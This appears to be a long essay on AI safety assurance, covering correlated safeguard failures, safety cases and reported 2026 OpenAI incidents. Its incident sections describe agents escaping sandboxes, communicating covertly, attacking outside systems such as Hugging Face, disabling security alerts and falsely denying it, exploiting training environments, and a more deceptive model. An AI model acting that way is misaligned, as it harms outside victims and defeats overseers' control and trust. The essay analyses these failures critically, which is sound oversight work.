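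Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested such programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in code written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half of the improvement expected from independent failures.

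Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect directly in AI safeguards. Yang tested five gates that inspect an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, before it runs. One gate was a list of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Each gate was run on 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that it should have blocked.

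Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The pattern list missed 13.4% on its own, but the list and a judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. On a stricter count, which treats passing an action to a human as a miss, all four judges combined equalled 1.65 independent layers. The patterns combined with a single judge equalled about two.

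*SAGE* recommends that developers use layers from different vendors, because layers with the same training data or base model tend to fail together. Yang found little benefit from this. Judges from different companies overlapped almost as much as judges from the same one, and combining different kinds of mechanism helped more. In monitors like OpenAI's, where one language model checks another, the second model may therefore add much less protection than one would expect from its own score.

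A safeguard's score can also improve without making the system safer. Adding patterns for cloud computing cut the pattern list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the strict count, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A developer could truthfully report that the list's miss rate fell by 20%, even though the system as a whole caught no more than before.

Yang is cautious about the pair that did better, the pattern list and the judges. The tests found no sign that they failed together, but there were too few cases to establish that they fail independently. The study also didn't test attackers who adapt to the gates. Someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and may be able to mislead the judges as well.

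Dung and Mai asked a similar question about alignment techniques, though they answered it by reasoning rather than measurement. They took seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail, and worked out which techniques each condition threatened. The three techniques that are cheapest to adopt had very similar weaknesses. These are training on human ratings, training on another model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to:

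- extreme or sudden jumps in capability
- models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- narrow training that unexpectedly causes misconduct elsewhere
- tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one
- good behaviour in training that does not carry over to new situations.

Some other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two models argue before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which directly alters a model's internal activity, isn't vulnerable to collusion between models, but a model that became deceptive early might evade it. Dung and Mai think the two methods, if compatible, would together cover almost every condition on their list, though it remains unclear whether debate works in practice.

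The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and it can't supply a beta factor because two techniques may share a weakness that seldom matters, or share only one that matters constantly. They also left out monitoring, which they consider a promising addition because it works so differently from training. Developers who combine alignment, monitoring and containment can cite this difference in their favour, provided that the monitor doesn't rely too heavily on what the monitored model writes.

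### What a clean test record proves

Testing the whole system avoids the problem of combining layers, but it takes many tests. The 3/n rule for years without a catastrophe also works for trials. If a system gets through n independent trials without failing, its failure rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is because the chance of n trials without a failure, at a small failure rate p, is about e⁻ⁿᵖ. When p is 3/n, that chance is e⁻³, or about 0.05.

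Running 300 trials without a failure supports a failure rate of at most 1%. Supporting a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. Even that rate may be too high for a widely used product, because at a million sessions a day it would mean 100 failures daily.

Developers find independence attractive because assuming it reduces the number of tests they need. To show directly that three safeguards together miss at most 0.1% of dangerous actions, a developer needs to test about 3,000 dangerous actions and find that none gets past all three. To show that one safeguard misses at most 10%, it needs to test only about 30 and find that the safeguard catches them all. If the developer can assume that the safeguards fail independently, it can multiply their miss rates. Then 90 component tests, plus that assumption, seem to support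 the same claim as 3,000 system tests, though with slightly less confidence because each of the three estimates can be wrong.

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A developer may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of one jailbreak than from a few, because the trials aren't independent. Unrepresentative trials can also make the result wrong. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 clean trials but omits a kind of request that makes up 2% of real traffic, and the system fails on half of those requests. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.01%, but the real failure rate is at least 1%. More trials of the same kind would increase the developer's confidence without revealing the problem.

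Yang's pattern list missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections that its makers had used to tune or extend it. It missed 52.9% in a third collection, which dealt mostly with cloud services and other areas the patterns did not target. The miss rate was higher because the work was different, not because anyone had attacked or changed the list.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish two ways in which an AI system can pass its tests and fail in use. Conditions may change, for instance because millions of users put more combined effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did. Or the dangerous inputs may be so rare that no tester tries one, but still turn up once the system is widely used.

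Test results also depend on the testing process. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give three basic requirements: the method for deciding whether a test passed must be sound, the procedure must be sound, and the tested software must be the software in use. They add that someone must show that nothing else could invalidate the results. The requirement about the software matters in practice. Yang found that the provider had answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign of the change was in the field that records which model replied.

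The rule for what counts as a pass can matter just as much. One of Yang's judges often referred doubtful actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The right figure depends on whether a human is there to review them, which a test of the judge alone can't show.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a test can distinguish a good system from a bad one. One measure they describe takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts its probability if the claim is false, and divides the result by the sum of the two probabilities. Suppose a reliable monitor would pass a test 95% of the time and an unreliable one 90% of the time. The measure is 0.05 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.03, so a pass is almost no evidence that the monitor is reliable. If the unreliable monitor would pass only 5% of the time, the measure rises to 0.9.

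This reasoning also applies to evidence from an earlier version of a system. If a testing tool worked well on the old version but the requirements have since changed, its record is not evidence that it will work under the new requirements unless we know more about how the tool works. Developers who reuse an old monitor on a new model face the same difficulty.

### How a safety case connects evidence to a claim

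A safety case sets out such assumptions where a reviewer can find them. It is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. It also includes arguments for why each level supports the one above.

A developer might divide the claim that customers can use an AI agent without an unacceptable risk of break-ins into three smaller claims, that the monitor covers everything the agent does, that it detects a break-in early enough, and that staff stop the agent in time. Detection scores would support the second claim, and records of drills the third. The developer also has to explain why scores on test cases predict performance on real ones, a step that is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument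 in between.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive where possible, which means that the claim above must be true if the claims below it are. When a developer divides a system into parts, a deductive step requires evidence that the list of parts is complete and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. Weight carries over, since an aircraft weighs as much as its components combined, but safety often doesn't. An agent that can only read private files can't leak them, and neither can an agent that can only send email, but an agent that can do both may leak them.

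Dividing a claim into parts also makes the doubts about each part add up. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims all being true and the developer is 95% confident in each, its confidence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, it would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did the same calculation for a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, and found that each component needed about 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. They expect that level of overall confidence to be even harder to reach for a complete safety case.

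The 60% figure assumes that the doubts about the ten claims are independent. Confidence in all ten would be 95% if the doubts always coincided and 50% if they never did. Overlapping doubts therefore help an argument that needs every claim to be true, whereas overlapping failures make a set of safeguards less reliable. A system may be safe for reasons that its developer failed to establish, so a 40% chance that some claim is false does not mean a 40% chance of disaster. The calculation measures how far the argument can support a decision to release the system.

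Barrett and colleagues note that a developer might do better by supporting one claim with several different arguments. As with layers, two arguments that each leave a 10% doubt would together leave only 1% if their doubts were independent. But arguments that rely on the same test will share its flaws.

### The dispute over safety cases for AI

Supporters like safety cases because they make developers explain why their evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues, who published one of the first detailed proposals for advanced AI safety cases, group these explanations into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. A developer would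 need new arguments as its old ones stopped working, and a reviewer could see when it had switched.

Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case must be about outcomes, so a company must show not only that it followed its own policy but also why following it keeps the risk acceptable. They think this approach suits regulators who don't yet know which rules to write. Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, so it makes sense for developers to propose and defend the safeguards. But reviewing a safety case requires judgement, and a weak case may pass. Outsiders can also scrutinise a public rule more easily than a long technical document that they may never see in full. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

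Feakins and colleagues come from safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases, and argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but too little of the method. In their field, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. They look for hazards early, change the design to remove or reduce them, and record which risks remain and who accepted them. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one step in confirming this. AI safety cases, by contrast, mostly justify a finished model by reporting that pre-release tests found nothing unacceptable.

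If the developer identifies a hazard before training, it can remove dangerous material from the training data or choose a design whose reasoning is easier to monitor. Once the model is finished, the developer can add filters and monitors, delay the release or argue that the risk is acceptable. Withholding the model is also much more expensive by then.

Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the work into separate documents. They criticise a proposal from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute for a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at another. For example, a model's reaction to a monitor depends partly on how the developer trained it. Separate safety cases for the training and the monitor could each look sound but leave out this connection.

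AI researchers have some answers to their critics. Clymer and colleagues divide a system into subsystems, but the last of their six steps is to look for ways interactions between the subsystems could cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues describe using safety cases throughout a system's life, as the critics acknowledge. OpenAI's recent guidelines call for a safety case before reinforcement learning begins, which partly meets the objection about timing. AI developers can also point out that aircraft designers specify what each part should do, whereas nobody fully specifies what a large model will learn. More of the evidence therefore has to come after training, however carefully the developer plans.

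Any large safety case has to be divided somehow. Feakins and colleagues' own example divides its argument into development, deployment and later monitoring, so dividing the system can't be the whole problem. The developer has to show that the parts together leave out nothing important. A final step headed "interactions" does this only if someone has the time and information to carry it out.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to the effect safety cases have on the people who write them. Feakins and colleagues report him as saying that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and aren't useful, because developers should focus on collecting evidence. In his original Redwood Research post, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he makes a narrower claim about what companies should publish. He wants the main document to be a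 risk report that gathers the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views. He still thinks developers should plausibly write a safety case, which the report would include and criticise.

He worries that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will become worse at noticing that it isn't. He expects the pressure to be greater because a company would very likely go ahead even without a good case, and would want the document to make the company look good. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise the same danger, which they call confirmation bias. To counter it, they propose that the writers search systematically for reasons the argument might fail, and even build a countercase for the opposite conclusion.

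Greenblatt also gives the main argument against his own proposal, which is that developers should bear the burden of proof and a risk report may seem to relieve them of it. If evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for more, a report may conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger. That sounds like permission to continue, whereas a company's failure to show that its system is safe, as in a failed safety case, sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but predicts that companies would respond with bad safety cases, and he doubts that pointing this out would be enough to stop them.

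Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to the AI version rather than to the method. A reader on Redwood Research's site doubted that renaming the document would change much, because researchers unwilling to discuss extreme dangers in a safety case would probably omit them from a risk report too. Another reader, commenting on a copy of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, thought the situation would be quite different if someone evaluated the safety cases and could restrict a company's research when safety was in doubt.

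This last reply seems the most important. Greenblatt's prediction assumes a company that reviews its own argument and has already decided to proceed. In that case, a risk report is probably more informative, because it is at least supposed to include evidence on both sides. If a reviewer can refuse permission, the company has to meet the burden of proof in practice, and a safety case makes better use of that requirement. None of the participants offers data on how either document affects the people who write it.

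### When known parts do lower the risk

Developers are right that familiar components can make a new safety technique less risky. Engineers already know many of the ways such components fail, so they can concentrate their tests on what is new. But a component's record supports a claim about the whole technique only under certain conditions.

A component's past record supports a claim about a new system only if the component does the same job in it. A language model's long record of summarising documents does not show that it can catch another model hiding its intentions. The two tasks use some of the same abilities, but ordinary documents are not written to deceive the model summarising them.

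The part must also work in the same conditions as when it was tested, including the kind of traffic, the model it watches, the tools available to that model and whether anyone is trying to defeat it. Yang's pattern list did the same job in all three collections, but its miss rate rose from about 6% to more than half.

Evidence about the parts supports a claim about the whole only if someone has tested the connections between them. A monitor may flag an action correctly, but the warning still has to reach a person who understands it and has the authority to act. OpenAI lost two and a half hours at this step in September, even though the monitor had worked correctly. Accident investigators in other industries have also traced disasters to parts that worked as designed but interacted badly.

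When a developer claims that its layers add up, the layers must also fail independently, or the developer must know how often they fail together. Yang's results suggest that using different mechanisms helps, but *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of nuclear plant controls, describes diversity as reducing common-cause failures without ever eliminating them.

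A developer that already tests each safeguard can often measure joint failures with little extra work, by running all the safeguards on the same dangerous actions and counting how many get past every one. Yang did this with 560 actions, enough to show that two judges both missed about five times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. A test of that size can show whether a developer's second and third layers add much protection, though it can't support a claim of one failure in a million. A regulator who receives separate scores for each safeguard could reasonably ask for the joint miss rate as well.

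## What happened when AI safeguards were put to use

A developer can test all its safeguards on the same dangerous actions to learn how often they fail together, but the test covers only actions that somebody thought to include. Developers argue that to find the dangerous actions they missed, they have to put a system to use and watch it. Outsiders can check this correction claim against events more easily than the other four, because in 2026 OpenAI published detailed accounts of several failures and what it changed after each.

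### The case for a limited release

Few critics dispute that a fixed set of tests cannot anticipate everything a model will do. In its July 2026 post on long-running models, OpenAI concluded that developers should combine tests with a limited release that they monitor and can pause or reverse. Developers would then use what they learn to improve their tests and safeguards before giving more people access.

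A limited release can let a developer discover a fault after fewer incidents than a public release would. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fault appears in one session in 1,000. A test of 300 sessions has a 74% chance of missing it. A limited release of 10,000 sessions would produce about ten cases, while a public release with a million sessions a day would produce about 1,000 on the first day. Starting small helps only if staff notice the ten cases and can stop the model, and if no single case does great harm.

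*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies similar reasoning to safety practices. Nuclear regulators can quantify a short list of risks, all involving damage to the reactor core. AI has no such list, and some questions about its dangers may have no well-grounded answer until the dangerous systems exist. Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could take decades, which is a long time to delay AI development, as some people want, or regulation, as others want. He would rather see companies adopt rough commitments now and improve them quickly, as they do with their products.

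He accepts that the resulting practices will often be "under-explained and under-justified" and that companies will later revise them. He suggests that critics focus less on the missing rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

This argument is a good defence of publishing a rough policy, which does little damage while people improve it, but a weaker defence of relying on a rough safeguard, because someone may get hurt before it is revised. Karnofsky warns companies not to confuse his approach with risk management in mature industries. A company that took this warning seriously would also limit what a model could access while its safeguards were provisional.

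### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI gives the example of a model it built to work alone for long periods, which had disproved a conjecture in geometry. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox had a good record until then partly because earlier models gave up when it blocked them.

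The harm was slight because the results concerned a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. If the model had published private data, closing the posting that quickly would still have been too late.

After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It also found that the model was forgetting instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them. OpenAI then tried out its new safeguards, judged everything they missed to be low in severity, and restored access. But one of the misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Severity ratings based on what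 happened can make a safeguard look better than it is, because a dangerous action that does no harm by luck is rated as minor.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though this somewhat slowed its own progress. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, was less reassured and warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI did address one underlying cause, the forgotten instructions, but the new tests were based on failures it had already seen.

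### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, its investigators linked the company's agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

OpenAI had given several assurances that seemed to cover such a case. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the company said it used a monitor across standard internal deployments. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deploying any model with High capability, and during development for models at the more dangerous Critical level. OpenAI later said it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. But the break-in began in cybersecurity evaluations of an internal research model the company never intended to release. Those evaluations ran with reduced safeguards and without the monitors.

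According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some then attacked outside systems while looking for ways to pass their test. METR counted about 1,200 communicating agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and credentials, and took control of part of an application run by another cloud company's customer. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, and the known victims outside OpenAI had no part in the evaluation.

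OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team saw some of the behaviour in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. Security staff repaired it and evaluations resumed, because the leaders handling the repair did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate. OpenAI did not detect the wider activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

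OpenAI's training may have been making the problem worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes received rewards for it. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training could lead to this kind of hacking incident. Learning from use requires someone to act on the evidence, which in this case arrived about six weeks before the breach.

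OpenAI can fairly reply that the safeguards it gives customers were not the ones that failed. In a test it built afterwards, adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that the customer safeguards work well against such behaviour, and that leaving them out greatly increased the risk. A developer has some reason to leave them out, since it wants to measure what a model can do without restraint, but it then needs stronger containment for the evaluation than for the product.

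Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), criticised OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the evaluation. A long-running agent can acquire new abilities as it works, and he argued that each new ability should prompt a fresh decision about which tools the agent may use and whether the task should continue.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It also required monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have tools. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. By November, OpenAI had concluded that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models.

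### A second escape, caught sooner

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced the August pause, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to thezvi, it queried a public chatbot. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and the published accounts identify no outside victim.

OpenAI had used the August pause to strengthen containment and monitoring. Containment failed again in September, but detection was much faster. In July, the security alert that led to the agents' discovery came 11 days after they regained internet access. In September, Business Today reports, the monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff still needed two and a half hours to end the run. This is some of the best evidence for the correction claim, because the monitor caught a new incident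 while it was happening and before anyone reported serious harm.

OpenAI then halted its most advanced training for 11 days and set teams of agents to attack its defences. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which leaves open the possibility of a route that is harder to exploit.

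The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

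OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. This is more cautious than OpenAI's position in the spring, and it doesn't depend on having found every flaw in an internet-connected sandbox. One employee had already given the reason for such caution, telling TIME anonymously that the company always tries to patch escapes but cannot patch everything "that a creative AI can do". The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* repeats these remarks.

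Within a week of the restart, monitoring failed in a different way. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two internal coding tasks on 3 and 6 October. In the first, an agent disabled automatic alerts to the security team. In the second, an agent removed monitoring from a program and falsely told the user that it hadn't. Neither case affected outsiders. OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). The company promised further reviews and stricter requirements, and began assessing whether its agents generally tend to evade monitoring.

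### A release that testing stopped

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model being stopped because of evidence before customers could use it. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, but GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and more prone to overstepping its instructions. It is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company.

Internal testing produced the decisive evidence, so the case shows that testing before release can work. It provides less evidence about limited deployment. OpenAI judged the model against its predecessor, so a model just as unsafe as the predecessor would have passed.

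OpenAI's commercial and safety motives are also hard to separate. According to thezvi, Altman explained that the model would not have been good for users, so both motives favoured the same decision. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted but that failed only on safety. OpenAI hopes to use the same underlying model for more training and future releases. If it trains those successors on the kinds of tasks that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it will need new tests to find out whether it has fixed the underlying fault or only the failures it knew about.

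### What a replay test can show

A replay test runs new safeguards on a past incident to check whether they would have prevented it. OpenAI has done this in two ways. For the long-running model, it put the model back into reconstructed tasks with the new safeguards switched on. The model could react to the safeguards, but, as OpenAI acknowledged, it may not misbehave in the same way twice. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI fed the recorded activity to its monitors. The recording is faithful to what happened, but the agents in it can't react to being monitored.

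In the second replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's belief that this would have given staff time to interrupt the activity. That is plausible, since even a response as slow as September's would have taken only a small part of 30 hours. OpenAI's belief also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, but they did not act effectively after the warnings in May and June.

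The replay is much weaker evidence about unknown failures, because OpenAI had improved its monitors' detection of the behaviours involved "using the hindsight of our investigation". Suppose a monitor that works well in general would pass the replay 99% of the time, and one that had only learned to recognise this incident would pass 95%. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one, a pass scores about 0.02 out of 1. But a failed replay would be very informative, since a monitor that misses a known incident is unlikely to do better on a new one.

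The July agents also wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that the group was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope". GPT-6 Astra is less likely to write such things down, and *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI has played down how much harder the model is to monitor. The same monitor might therefore miss the same conduct by a newer model. Written reasoning also does not always reflect a model's aims. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responds that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

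The October failures involved attempts to switch off a monitor. The July recording could not test this because no monitor was running on the July evaluations. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI has published no independent validation of the replay and is still assessing whether its first-stage detectors recognise unknown kinds of misconduct.

A developer could make replays more informative by withholding some incidents from the people who build the monitor. The builders would tune the monitor on the other incidents and freeze its settings, and different people would then test it on the withheld ones. The September escape was a little like such a test because the monitor had not been tuned on it. But it was a single case, and it resembled July's in the most important respect, since in both a model reached the internet from a closed environment.

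### Who bears the cost of learning

Companies usually describe a limited deployment by its number of users. This is a reasonable measure of exposure for a chatbot that only answers questions, but an agent that can reach the internet may harm people who have never used it. The model behind most of the July breach, for example, had no outside users.

OpenAI found other incidents as it searched its records. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article drawing on the BBC, reports that agents tried to get past protections on public websites, including the US Census Bureau's. OpenAI said the government data they reached in these cases was public. It also found at least 53 incidents in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company conceded this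 was not an appropriate use of it.

Critics object that these people and organisations bore the risk of OpenAI's learning without agreeing to it. Common Dreams quotes David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, who refused to celebrate the company's disclosure of the July breach and said he would do so "when they stop putting my life at risk". Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argued that a developer should train its agents only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with other businesses, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the developer's problem. thezvi would accept some risk of damage, provided OpenAI could pay for the damage and did. Compensation would give the company a reason to be careful, but it would not help much if the damage were catastrophic.

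Developers reply that holding back also harms people. OpenAI expects other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon, and some people will use them for deliberate attacks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports the company's argument that capable models can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but concluded that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. OpenAI's mistakes have also delayed its research, and the company notifies affected organisations and lets them decide whether to make an incident public.

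These are good reasons to study dangerous capabilities, but not to study them where a failure can reach outsiders. OpenAI has largely accepted this by taking its frontier training offline. It can't avoid the problem entirely, because a model trained only on stored web pages will eventually be used on the live internet, probably by employees. By then, the company should at least know more about the model and be able to give it access gradually, though most of the people a failure could affect will still not have been asked whether they accept the risk.

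### Why disclosed incidents are not a sample

We can't tell from the public cases how often safeguards fail, because these cases include only the failures that someone detected, investigated and chose to disclose. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* adds that OpenAI had about 50 petabytes of data to review and expected the review to take months. Some of the organisations involved asked OpenAI to keep their names confidential.

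Outside researchers have found attacks by OpenAI's agents that the company had not announced. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes research that identified attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. The researchers also found signs that the agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September.

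Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own after OpenAI's July disclosure, but it is risky to rank developers by the number of incidents they disclose, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will look worse than one that never searches. Reported successes are selected too, since OpenAI could publicise September's 15-minute alert only because the monitor raised one.

A single incident refutes the claim that a sandbox will contain a model. To estimate a failure rate, outsiders would also need to know how many sessions the company ran, what share it monitored, and how much misconduct it found when it checked sessions that had raised no alarm. OpenAI already collects some of this information by sending a random 5% of cleared activity for further review. If it regularly published those results, along with the number of sessions behind them, outsiders would learn more about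 the monitor than they would from a longer list of incidents.

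## What accident inquiries found about earlier claims of this kind

Outsiders know about OpenAI's failures mostly because OpenAI described them. After a fatal accident at sea or in the air, official investigators can learn far more about what a company knew and when, because they can take testimony from its staff, read its internal records and examine the wreckage. AI developers invite comparison with these industries, as OpenAI did when it measured its safety cases against those of aviation and nuclear power.

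Four cases from older industries involve claims like those AI developers make. Two of them, involving a submersible and an airliner, ended in fatal accidents. In the third, a frozen wall around a nuclear plant worked less completely than its designers intended. In the fourth, a disputed way of fuelling rockets went into use after NASA had tested whether the objections to it were valid.

### Titan's hull monitor

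The submersible Titan carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Its builder, OceanGate, made the hull from carbon fibre and glued it to titanium rings at each end. Carbon fibre is lighter than steel or titanium, but it was not approved for submersible pressure hulls.

Owners of submersibles can ask a classification society, an independent body that sets standards for ships, to review the design, witness important tests and inspect the vessel regularly. OceanGate planned to do this but dropped the plan in 2018. *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019), a post on the company's website, argued that most accidents come from operators' mistakes, which classification does not address. It also called explaining every innovation to outsiders before real-world testing "anathema to rapid innovation".

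OceanGate put sensors inside its submersible's hull to listen for sounds of damage and measure how the hull deformed under pressure. It claimed both that this was an "innovative safety system" and that it would reveal a compromised hull long before anyone's life was at risk, so that the pilot could return to the surface. It added that classed submersibles had to prove their depth rating only every three years, whereas its monitor checked the hull on every dive.

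OceanGate had some evidence that the monitor would work. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), an outside specialist wrote in 2018 that the system should detect an approaching failure early enough to prevent a disaster. Loud signals had also preceded failure in tests of one-third scale models. Engineers stopped one such test in 2020 because the monitoring data showed that the model was about to collapse.

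These tests were too few to establish that a warning would always come. Suppose the monitor had given a warning before each of four failures. At 95% confidence, that record would still be compatible with a monitor that misses slightly more than half of all failures, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. OceanGate also never tested a full-size hull to failure, so it did not know what its sensors would detect as the real vessel approached collapse.

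The scale models provided clearer evidence about the hull itself. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, records how far they fell short of what the engineering analysis predicted.

| Design | Predicted collapse depth | Depth at which a one-third scale model collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| First hull | 13,200 m | 4,200 m |
| Second hull | 7,500 m | 2,800 m |

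OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre for the second design's result, changed its manufacturing method and built the full-size hull. It tested this hull four times in a pressure chamber, mainly to prove it could survive at the depth of the Titanic. The finished vessel made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took passengers to the wreck.

The monitor had serious weaknesses in use. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, decided how many sounds would turn the display yellow or red, and no employee could explain how he had chosen the numbers. He refused to add an audible alarm. Employees said that a yellow warning meant ending the dive, but the Coast Guard's investigators found no written rule requiring this and no dive that had ended because of a warning. The count restarted with each dive, so damage that built up over a season did not bring the display closer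 to red. Three of the eight acoustic sensors were probably not working throughout the last two seasons. The 105-point checklist that staff used before each dive did not cover the monitor or the hull.

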